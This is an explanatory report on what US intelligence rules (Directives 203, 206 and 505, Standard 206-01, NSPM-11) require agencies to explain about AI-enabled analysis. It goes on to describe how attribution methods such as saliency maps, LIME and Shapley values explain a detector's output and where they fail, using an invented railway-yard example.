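# Explainability standards for AI-enabled intelligence analysis: what must be explained to analysts, reviewers, policymakers and the public

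## How does AI enter intelligence analysis, and what is there to explain?

Intelligence analysis turns information that a state has gathered, much of it in secret, into judgements that officials can act on. Explainability, a term from computer science, means how well people can understand how an AI system arrives at its output. It became an issue for intelligence agencies when they adopted machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Agencies now use machine learning to find objects in imagery, sort intercepted messages, summarise reporting and draft text. AI-enriched intelligence is intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine-learning analysis or generative AI. Most of the public record concerns the United States, whose intelligence agencies form the Intelligence Community (IC) under the Director of National Intelligence.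 They include the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

Explanation matters a good deal in intelligence analysis because readers usually cannot observe the events for themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and to interpret what it finds. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so a case officer recruits someone who can. An analyst who uses software for part of the job delegates that part again. With generative AI, it goes to systems whose inner workings "not even their designers can entirely explain", as a self-described sceptic wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published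 in the CIA's journal.

### From collection to the policymaker

Intelligence work is conventionally described as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. In an invented example, collection begins when a satellite photographs four long shapes under tarpaulin in a railway yard and, in the same week, a listening station records a telephone call between two supply officers. Processing makes this raw material usable: a person or a program marks the shapes as possible missile launchers, and transcribes and translates the call. In the analysis stage, an all-source analyst, who works with every kind of reporting, compares both items with agents' reports and earlier assessments. She weighs the possible explanations (a deployment, an exercise, tanker wagons) and reaches a judgement.

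In production, analysts turn that judgement into an analytic product, a finished report or briefing for a reader outside the analytic team. Reviewers check the draft against the nine tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and either release it or send it back. In dissemination, the released product goes to the policymaker.

Information can go missing at every handover. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Daniel Suitor, an engineer at the AI vendor Legion Intelligence, lists what should accompany the work: the customer's original question, the context and limits of the sources, the evidence for and against, the analytic line so far, and a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. His firm has an interest in what he recommends, but his example does not depend on any product. An analyst pastes the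 body of a report into an AI system and asks for a synthesis. She knows what she left out, but her reviewer doesn't because he sees only the synthesis.

People need explanations for different decisions. The analyst has to decide, often in minutes, whether to use one output. The reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports a sentence in a report, without having watched the tool run. The policymaker has to decide how much to rely on a judgement. An overseer, such as a member of a legislative committee or an inspector general, has to judge whether an agency uses its tools lawfully and competently over many thousands of outputs. Citizens pay for the system and may appear in its data but see almost nothing of it, so they need grounds for trusting the arrangement as a whole.

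### Three kinds of tool

Detectors and classifiers work mostly at the processing stage. An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a label ("launcher") and a score, usually between 0 and 1. A classifier labels and scores a whole item, for instance by attaching a speaker's name to a recording. Project Maven, a US military programme, applied this kind of computer vision to operational imagery. A commentary in the national security outlet The Cipher Brief credits it with changing the economics of imagery support to combat units. The Army's intelligence chief, Lieutenant General Michelle Schmidt, cited AI-enabled target recognition as a key way to speed up targeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*.

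Ranking and triage tools sit between processing and analysis. They score each item for likely relevance and sort the items by score, and the analyst reads from the top until time runs out. The commentary in The Cipher Brief describes an NSA programme that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can triage millions of intercepted communications and read only the relevant fraction. Somebody may catch a mistaken detection because it appears on a screen, but an intercept wrongly ranked near the bottom is never read, so nobody asks for an explanation of its ranking.

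Language models, which generate text word by word from patterns in a very large body of writing, are used in the analysis and production stages. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses them to summarise open-source material, such as foreign news, and to answer analysts' questions through a chatbot. The assistants that the CIA plans would go further, helping both to draft key judgements and to compare drafts with tradecraft standards.

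In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the same CIA journal, Pfaff (2026) argues that older technology changed the inputs to analysis (more sensors, more data) and left the reasoning to people, whereas generative models help frame the problem and form hypotheses. In this account, the analyst becomes an arbiter of machine-made reasoning. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argues mainly from theories of cognition and offers no observations of analysts using the tools, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Whether Pfaff is right affects what an agency needs to record. If a language model is one more tool, the agency can probably cite its output like any other source. But if the model shapes the question before the analyst has formed a view, a citation would not show that influence, and the record would have to include what the analyst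 asked and when.

The tools do not always follow the order of the stages. The Air Force has joined experiments with predictive sensor tasking, in which software helps to choose what a sensor looks at next, so a model's output can determine what gets collected. At the other end of the cycle, the commentary in The Cipher Brief imagines an ambassador who queries an AI system half an hour before a meeting, with no analyst in between, and says that elements of this already exist. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* calls the cycle an industrial-era artefact, popularised by the CIA's Sherman Kent soon after the Second World War, when information was scarce and readers were few. The cycle may well be outdated as a description of the work, but its stages still help in thinking about explanation because they mark the points where one person starts to rely on what another has done. In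 the ambassador's case, the ambassador relies on the output without what an analyst or reviewer would have known about it.

### How far use had gone by late 2026

Two years earlier, use was narrow. In May 2024, according to Fortune (2024), OSIRIS was the only language model in agency-wide use that the CIA had disclosed. That September the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US non-profit that favours faster adoption, complained in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) that analytic managers had banned generative AI or limited it to small jobs such as summarising documents.

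On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told an SCSP event that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reports him saying that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and planned to add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms. He said the assistant "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help them draft, edit and spot trends. He expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

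Accounts differ on how much humans contributed to the AI-made report. Defense One says AI generated it, which could still mean that an analyst chose the topic, supplied the material and corrected the text. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* calls it the "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes no human involvement at all, though its text says only that the report "may be the first". None of them quotes Ellis using those stronger words about the report. They also don't identify its subject, sources or readers, or say whether anyone reviewed it before it went out. It seems safe to say only that the CIA claims the report had no human author.

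The number of projects is just as hard to interpret. The Decoder describes the 300 as projects the CIA tested, in areas such as data processing and translation. A project being tested may have only a few users, or none by the following year.

Later statements show a push for speed. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to buy AI faster and work more with commercial firms. According to Insurance Journal (2026), US guidelines did not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires. On 30 June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" and promised to take "smart risks", while maintaining that "only people can decide which path to follow". *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026) cites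 nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months but gives no figures for how often any tool is right.

The DIA was by then catching up. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, described a 90-day sprint to build the agency's first enterprise AI platform and an update to its ChatDIA tool to let it work with agents. He said that how those agents should interact with one another was a "tradecraft" matter that needed more work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. In September the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts finish tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The NSA also planned a mission centre for AI as part of a reorganisation. Collins, relying on press reports with unnamed sources, expected the reorganisation to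 begin in October 2026 and to be fully in operation by January 2027.

Almost all of this comes from officials' statements, often made to audiences of contractors or advocates of AI adoption. The statements are good evidence of intent and reasonable evidence that particular tools exist. They are weak evidence of how many analysts rely on the tools and no evidence of how well they perform.

### What "explain" can mean

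A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output, such as a map of the pixels that most raised the detector's score for one tarpaulin in the railway yard. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the inputs it handles, for example, that the detector is reliable in open desert but performs poorly in snow.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. If the highlighted pixels drove the score, blanking them out should lower it. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader, faithful or not. A highlight that traces the outline of a launcher will look right to an analyst even if the score came from tyre tracks beside it.

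Provenance is the recorded chain from a statement back through each tool and processing step to the original source. For example, a sentence in an intelligence product might trace back to a model's summary, then to a translated transcript, then to the recording of a call. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes are true. A detector is calibrated if the share of correct detections at each score equals that score, so about 90 of every 100 launcher detections scored 0.9 really are launchers.

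These terms separate four questions that the word "explain" can cover: where the output came from, why the model gave it, how often such outputs are right, and who is responsible for it. Agencies' own lists tend to cover only some of them. For example, the commentary in The Cipher Brief attributes to Ellis questions about how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to attach to it, how to tell machine synthesis from human judgement, and what standards should govern its use in finished intelligence. These questions don't cover why a model produced its output or who is responsible when that output is wrong.

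Suppose the product about the railway yard states that four missile launchers have arrived, and it has a perfect provenance record covering the image, the time, the detector version, the score of 0.9, the language model's draft and the analyst's edits. The policymaker can trace the sentence to the photograph and still not know whether the shapes are launchers, because the detection may be false even if every step was recorded correctly. A faithful local explanation adds that the score depended on the length of the shapes and their shadows. But tanker wagons are also long and cast shadows, and the explanation doesn't show how often the detector confuses the two.

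Somebody has to check past results to learn how often detections with a given score are correct. If 150 of 200 earlier detections with scores near 0.9 proved correct, the true rate is 75%, and anyone who read 0.9 as a probability was too confident. But 75% is an average over other images, so we can't tell from it whether these four shapes were identified correctly. It also may not hold for a railway yard in winter if the test images showed desert airfields.

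If a government then acts on the report and the launchers turn out to be wagons, somebody has to answer for the mistake. It might be the analyst who accepted the detection, the reviewer who released the sentence, or the official who approved the detector for terrain where nobody had tested it. The provenance record, the pixel map and the error rate are evidence, but they don't determine who is responsible. If the agency decides in advance that the analyst is responsible, it still hasn't shown that she had any way of knowing the detector was wrong.

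## What do the rules require agencies to explain?

US rules decide in advance who is responsible for AI-enabled analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) writes the rules that all US intelligence agencies share. Its main rule on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cited as Intelligence Community Directive 505, makes staff responsible and accountable for any analysis or decision that draws on AI. Several documents, some more binding than others, set out what those staff have a right to know about their tools.

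Statutes rank highest, followed by presidential memoranda, ODNI directives, the ODNI standards that fill in the directives' details, and ethics guidance. A rule's force also depends on its verb. "Shall" and "must" impose a duty, while "should" states what ODNI expects but leaves an agency some room to do otherwise.

### The statute and the president's memorandum

Congress put its requirements in section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code and addressed most of them to the Director of National Intelligence. According to the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, the Director must establish policies on how agencies acquire, develop and use AI within one year of 22 December 2023. Under the version on Congress.wiki, those policies must include minimum guidelines for evaluating model performance, minimum documentation for tools from outside suppliers, and minimum standards for documenting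 synthetic or altered training data. The Director must review each policy every year.

The statute introduces continuous monitoring, performance objectives, audits and security tests with the words "such as by", so they are only examples of what the guidelines might contain. Under a firmer clause, the chief AI officer for the whole IC, or another officer whom the Director names, "shall" set standards for testing models in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for nine qualities. Transparency is one of the nine, but the section doesn't define it. The section names machine translation, object detection and object recognition as common uses to test. The list is open-ended, but text generation is not on it. For the detector in the railway yard, a benchmark of this kind could supply the missing error rate for winter terrain, if someone judged that the risk justified collecting the images.

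The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs agencies to buy AI faster. Its addressees include the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability. These requirements concern how a system behaves and who answers for it, so an agency could meet them with a model whose inner workings nobody understands.

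NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024 with a companion framework on AI governance and risk management. That framework prohibited agencies from disseminating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. The prohibition was formally still in force in April 2026, when the CIA announced its first AI-generated report, so that report should have carried a warning if it had no human author.

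### Directive 203: the standards for a finished product

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, governs analytic products and the reviews that agencies carry out on them. Every product "shall" be consistent with its nine tradecraft standards. A product should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methodologies;
2. express and explain the uncertainties in its major judgements;
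3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show its relevance to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements have changed or stayed the same;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where that helps.

The overall duty is mandatory, but ODNI wrote most of the detail with "should" and lets agencies apply the standards to suit a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. It used "must" in only a few places, including the rule that analysts who express likelihood choose from two sets of terms.

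| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A product that mixes the two sets must carry a disclaimer. Analysts must also state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Confidence is the analyst's view of how solid the basis for a judgement is. An analyst may write, for example, that an attack is likely, and in another sentence that she has high confidence in this assessment.

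Machine scores are hard to fit into this scheme. An analyst who converted the railway-yard detector's 0.9 directly into words would write "very likely", but its record of 75% correct supports only "likely". Directive 203 doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't explicitly forbid this conversion. The first standard is the obvious one to apply to a detector, because the word "methodologies" is broad enough to include one. On that reading, analysts should state in the product that software found the launchers and describe how good the software is.

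### Directive 206: the endnotes

The first standard depends on a companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206. It applies only to the types of product that agencies designate in consultation with ODNI. Those products must carry a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. Each endnote must give the source's originator, its date, usually its title, an identifier precise enough to retrieve it, and several classification markings. A source descriptor, in the endnote or the main text, describes factors that affect the source's quality, such as its access to the information, its possible bias or the chance of deception.

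ODNI wrote Directive 206 in 2015, but it defines a source broadly, as any discrete parcel of information that contributes to the basis for analysis or affects it. That would seem to include a model's output. However, an endnote "should" point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If an analyst relies on a language model's summary of forty reports and follows this rule, she will cite the reports instead of the summary, and the endnotes won't mention the model. Citing the reports is good practice as long as she has read them.

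The retention rule fits AI well, though its drafters cannot have intended it to. When a source is dynamic, ephemeral or outside an agency's normal storage, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If the product's judgements hold for a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. ODNI's examples of such sources include the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 that meant a chat between people, but the wording also covers an analyst's exchange with a chatbot.

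Some of these duties have exceptions. ODNI may exempt a type of product if an agency expects its mission to consistently prevent compliance. In a crisis, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. The agency removes all sourcing before any public release.

ODNI also tells analysts to avoid exhaustive source lists and bars them from adding references merely to show how widely they searched. A reader of the endnotes therefore learns which intercepts supported a judgement, but nothing about those that a triage tool ranked too low for anyone to read.

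### Directive 505: the tool and its users

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It uses "shall" for almost every duty. It covers AI that agencies develop, acquire or use, with three exemptions. The widest is for tools that are free to the public and that an agency uses lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as the public. Only the clause on risk management applies to those tools, so most of the directive doesn't cover an analyst's use of a free chatbot to look up the dimensions of tanker wagons. The exemption probably doesn't extend to a copy of a public model on a classified network, because the public can't access that copy. The statute supports this reading, since it requires the Director to apply the AI policies to such copies "to the greatest extent possible". The other exemptions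 cover trials of a product before purchase, and software from a parent department that is neither on IC networks nor used for intelligence.

Several duties concern what an agency must know about its own tools. AI "shall be auditable" for performance and for compliance with guidance. The agency must audit it periodically, and its own personnel must be able to review and verify the results. The agency must also test its tools for unexpected shifts in performance, at intervals it chooses. These duties do not require the agency to give an analyst the latest error rate, although users must learn how to report a problem.

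ODNI also requires a model registry, a central inventory in which agencies document every AI model. Other agencies should be able to search it, although sensitive entries may go into separate registries. The IC's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains, so the directive doesn't guarantee that entries include test results or known failures. The same clause requires agencies to track "AI provenance" throughout a system's life. This seems to mean the history of the model, such as who built it and how it has changed, rather than the chain of sources behind a particular sentence.

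Agencies may also waive minimum risk-management practices on their own authority. They must report each waiver to the IC's chief AI officer within three days, and that officer makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The directive sets no criteria for granting a waiver and doesn't require anyone to tell the analysts who use the tool about it.

The duty to readers is narrower. Recipients of IC data "shall be informed", for instance by a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" that data. ODNI didn't define "substantially" or say who has to give the notice. In the railway-yard case, the detector surely counts, because without it perhaps nobody would have looked at the shapes. A language model that only tidied the prose probably doesn't count. Pfaff worries about a case between these two, in which a model suggests the hypotheses and a person writes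 every word.

Even when the duty applies, operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods can override it. An agency that wants to hide the existence of a detector could plausibly claim this exception, though the claim is weaker when the recipient already holds the clearances for the imagery. An agency that does give notice can satisfy the clause with an "AI-assisted" watermark that doesn't identify the tool, its error rate, or the part of the text it affected.

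Staff who work with AI "shall be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" its recommendations and findings "when appropriate". This may be the directive's most important protection for an analyst. It gives her the authority to reject the detector's output but doesn't specify what information she must have to do so sensibly. If she has only a box and a score, her rejection may be no better than a guess.

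Two further clauses provide part of what she needs. The first requires traceability of data across AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". This is straightforward for a detector, since software can store each box with its image. An agency can also log a language model's inputs and outputs, but it is harder to show which document supports which sentence. The qualifier allows for that difficulty and lets the agency decide how much effort to make.

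Under the second clause, agencies "shall" design and deploy AI, "when relevant", so that staff can meet analytic standards, including Directives 203 and 206. This is the closest Directive 505 comes to an explainability requirement, and what a tool must explain depends on what the analyst's product must contain. If an analyst has to write endnotes, a summariser that doesn't show which report each statement came from makes this difficult or impossible. The agency then has a reason to change the tool or keep it out of finished intelligence. If she has to explain uncertainty, she needs a score she can interpret. The clause doesn't say how a tool should provide this information.

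Classification can limit who sees this information. If a model might reveal classified data that an agency has exposed it to, its output takes the highest classification and most restrictive markings of all that data, unless existing guidance justifies something else. Readers of a report with a lower classification might therefore not be allowed to see the record of how the model contributed to it.

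### Standard 206-01: how to cite an AI tool

The most specific rules are in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which applies Directive 206 to open-source intelligence and public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 and that it replaced a non-public standard from 2017. Pangea Research, which explains the rules to open-source investigators, says the 2017 standard didn't mention AI. The new one defines AI broadly enough to include computer vision and generative models.

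Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's checklist, gives the fields that an analyst must document for an AI-assisted source:

- the name of the tool or system;
- performance metrics, such as precision and recall;
- the origin of the training data;
- the model version and relevant parameters.

Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Parameters are settings, such as the score above which the detector reports an object. With generative AI, the prompt matters too. Babel Street, a vendor of open-source intelligence tools, reproduces a sample descriptor from the standard that names an invented chatbot and gives the full prompt, a request for a report on the history of Beijing. The prompt doesn't show whether the answer was good, so the other fields have to provide that information.

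Pangea Research compares citing a model to citing a human source. The training data correspond to the source's access, the accuracy rate to reliability, and the known failures to limitations. The comparison works well for the railway yard. If the citation stated that the detector's precision was 75% and that its training images came from desert airfields, a reader would have reason to be cautious about winter terrain before relying on the launcher detections. She could not learn this as directly from a provenance record or a map of influential pixels.

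The standard also covers data from a commercial provider that is not the original source. The citation should identify who created the data, where it is hosted and any enrichments or changes made to it. The sourcing required depends on the product. Full assessments need quality descriptors, curated summaries need only identify their sources, and internal research holdings need good metadata but no formal citations.

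The main limit of the citation rules is that they cover only public or commercial material, although Bob Wilkinson of the OSINT Foundation, a professional association, told Federal News Network that they apply to all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting. The rules cover the detector if the photograph of the railway yard came from a commercial satellite, but for a government satellite photograph the analyst has to rely on the word "methodologies" in Directive 203 and the traceability clause in Directive 505, even if the detector produces the same four boxes.

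### Guidance below the directives

ODNI's 2020 *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* is written as guidance and commits the agencies in general terms to reliability, security and scientific rigour. A companion framework turns the principles into questions for the people who build or buy a tool. One question, in the copy published by StratML, is which performance metrics suit the tool, given the risks that mission managers, analysts and consumers see. Another, in a section on explainability and interpretability (a related term for how readily a person can follow what a model does), is what level of either the tool's purpose requires. That question is the clearest reference to the workings of a model in any of the US documents.

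Later rules have given this guidance more force than it had in 2020. The statute requires the Director's AI policies to be consistent with the principles and framework or their successors. Directive 505 makes following the IC's ethics guidance part of the minimum safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. An agency that never asked how explainable a tool needed to be would therefore have some difficulty claiming that it had complied, although no rule sets the level required.

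ODNI has also issued interim guidance on how agencies acquire and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The United Kingdom's nearest equivalent to Directive 203 is the Common Analytical Standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office within the Cabinet Office. The office also publishes a "probability yardstick", which ties verbal terms to numerical ranges much as the US table does, but with deliberate gaps between neighbouring ranges.

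### What is in force in late 2026

ODNI has amended Directive 203 since 2015, but no published version contains an amendment on AI. One amendment put a memorandum of August 2022 into effect and changed the position of the ombuds, who takes analysts' complaints about bias or politicisation. A later one required annual training in the standards. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still included Directives 203, 206 and 505 and Standard 206-01 in its list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI's official list, also called *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 203. The FAS list gives only the original date of Directive 203 and omits the amendments, so it can't rule out another small change. But The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article of May 2026, still counted nine standards and called for them to be modernised because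 they suit a world of scarce and secret information.

The status of Directive 505 is less clear. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz also describes NSM-25 as replaced. Directive 505 tells agencies to carry out impact assessments consistent with NSM-25, and it bases its risk-management framework on NSM-25's use restrictions and minimum practices. Both clauses now refer to a memorandum that no longer applies, and it's unclear what an agency would be waiving if it waived a minimum practice.

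The rest of the directive doesn't depend on NSM-25. The directive's legal authority comes from statutes and from Executive Order 12333, the standing order on intelligence activities, and its clauses on audit, registration, notice, rejection and traceability can be applied as written without NSM-25. A technical amendment after the change of administration updated the directive to reflect the new president's orders on diversity programmes and left those clauses in place. They most likely still bind the agencies.

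| Document | Who has the duty | Force | Main limits | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3334m | Director of National Intelligence, chief AI officers | "shall" | many details are only examples | in force |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | heads of agencies | presidential direction | general terms | in force |
| Directive 203 (2015) | agencies and analysts | "shall" overall, mostly "should" in detail | adapts to product and deadline | in force, no public amendment for AI |
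| Directive 206 (2015) | agencies and analysts | mostly "shall" | designated products only, exemptions | in force |
| Directive 505 (January 2025) | agencies and chief AI officers | "shall" | free public tools, security exceptions, waivers | in force, partly tied to a rescinded memorandum |
| Standard 206-01 (December 2024) | analysts who cite open or commercial information | citation rules | scope excludes classified sources | in force |
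| Ethics principles and framework (2020) | people who build or use AI | guidance | few fixed answers | current, with some force through later rules |
| National security AI framework (October 2024) | agencies | prohibitions and minimum practices | waivers | apparently rescinded with NSM-25 |
| Interim guidance on foundation models | agencies | guidance | provisional | unclear after NSPM-11 |

The rules may change further. Executive Gov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* reports that in August 2026 ODNI was still working on a policy blueprint and standards to speed up AI adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, fears that this speed is weakening safeguards. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights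 and privacy.

### Do the rules ask how a model works?

The rules require agencies to explain their analysis and its basis, but hardly require them to explain how an AI model reached a result. Under Directive 203, a product must explain which sources matter most, how uncertainty affects a judgement, what follows if an assumption proves wrong, and why a judgement has changed. Directive 206 requires an explanation when a reader couldn't otherwise see why a source is relevant. Directive 505 imposes no duty to make a model explainable or interpretable. Standard 206-01 covers a tool's training data and settings, but an analyst could know all of these and still have no idea why the tool gave a particular tarpaulin a score of 0.9.

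One can defend this because agencies have never needed to know how an informant thinks in order to use what he tells them. They ask what he could have seen and how often he has been right, and they can ask the same about a detector. The defence is strongest for tools that repeat one narrow task, because someone can check a sample of the results and count the errors. It also assumes that the tool doesn't change. An agency must give the IC's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade a function it performs for the community. But no clause requires anyone to tell analysts when an error rate was measured on an older version of the tool.

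The defence is weaker when a language model helps to form the judgement itself. Under the sixth tradecraft standard, coherent reasoning should support every judgement. A well-argued paragraph meets that standard even if the model reached its conclusion in some other way, because the standard concerns the written argument. But ODNI also says in Directive 203 that analysts "must" work with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning. An analyst who adopts a model's hypothesis can examine the argument that came with it and accept that reasoning as her own, but she can't be aware in the same way of the assumptions that led the model to offer that hypothesis rather than another.

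## Can an analyst learn why a detector or classifier gave its answer?

Under US rules, an analyst may reject a detector's output, but her agency doesn't have to show her why the detector gave one tarpaulin in the railway yard a score of 0.9. Researchers have worked on this question for more than a decade, and most of their methods are attribution methods, which divide a score among the parts of an input according to how much each contributed. These methods explain a finished model without changing it, so a vendor can add one to almost any tool. Since a detector returns many boxes, the software must first select a single number to explain, in this case the launcher score of one box.

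### How the software produces an explanation

A saliency map is a heatmap over the image. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. The software works backwards from the network's launcher score to calculate this rate for every pixel in the photograph, then gives the highest rates the strongest colours. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write the map as E = ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the image.

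A gradient measures only how tiny changes to the image affect the score. If the tarpaulin is so obvious that making it a little brighter hardly moves the score, its gradient will be near zero even though the score depends on it. A variant called Integrated Gradients addresses this by fading the photograph in from a blank image and adding up the gradients along the way. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses one of the network's last layers, which holds many small grids, each showing where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the launcher score rises with it, adds the grids together and discards negative values, which leaves a coarse blob over part of the photograph.

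LIME builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the detector only on one image and altered copies of it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) summarises the procedure. The software divides the photograph into patches that follow its visible structure, makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the detector on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula might start at 0.15 and add 0.40 if the tarpaulin is visible, 0.25 if its shadow is visible and 0.10 if the tyre tracks are visible. The analyst sees the patches with the largest numbers.

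A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different answer. Someone chooses the answer to aim for, say a launcher score below 0.5, and the kinds of change to allow. The software searches for the smallest allowed change that produces that answer. It might report that the score would have fallen below 0.5 if the shapes had been three metres shorter. If the search may alter any pixel, it can often find faint specks that change the answer but mean nothing to an analyst. Many different changes may work equally well, and she may see only one. But she can check the claim by running the altered photograph through the detector.

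Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the image and the payout is the score. Let v(S) be the score when the detector receives only the parts in the set S and the software fills in the rest with something else. The value of part i, out of n parts, is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

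The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is how much the score rises when i is added to the parts in S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those parts come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average rise in the score from adding a part, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. The values always add up to the difference between the score with all the parts and the score with none. An exact calculation for 30 parts needs more than a billion combinations, so SHAP, the usual software, estimates the values.

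### One score, two rankings

In this invented example, A is the four shapes in the railway yard and B is the ground around them. A detector can't score an image with a hole in it, so the software fills the missing part with pieces of other images, which are called the background dataset. Here it first uses pictures of empty desert airfields, then pictures of other railway yards, many with wagons in them.

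| | Desert airfields as background | Railway yards as background |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| v(A) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| v(B) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| v(A,B) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of A, the shapes | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value of B, the ground | 0.35 | 0.45 |

With the airfields, A raises the score by 0.30 if it is added before B (from 0.10 to 0.40) and by 0.60 if it is added after B (from 0.30 to 0.90), an average of 0.45. B adds 0.20 or 0.50, an average of 0.35. With the railway yards, A adds only 0.10 or 0.20, averaging 0.15, while B adds 0.40 or 0.50, averaging 0.45. The ranking of A and B reverses even though the detector, the photograph and the score of 0.9 are the same.

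Both calculations are correct. The shapes account for more of the score when the software compares the image with an empty airfield, but the ground accounts for more when it uses other railway yards. This is because the software often replaces the shapes with wagons from those yards, and the score stays at 0.70. An analyst who has to tell launchers from wagons probably wants the second comparison, but a heatmap doesn't show which background the software used.

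*GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements either to how a method fills in missing parts or to how it treats effects that appear only when parts are combined. In the airfield column, for example, the shapes alone add 0.30 and the ground alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.80. The Shapley formula splits the extra 0.30 equally between them, but another method could reasonably give all of it to the shapes.

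### Does the map depend on the model at all?

Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing the learned weights in trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that explains the network should change as the weights are replaced. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards, stayed the same even when the network could no longer recognise anything, as did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. The positive and negative values in Integrated Gradients maps became scrambled, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture.

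Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model. A heatmap that neatly traces a launcher may therefore look convincing to an analyst simply because the launcher has edges.

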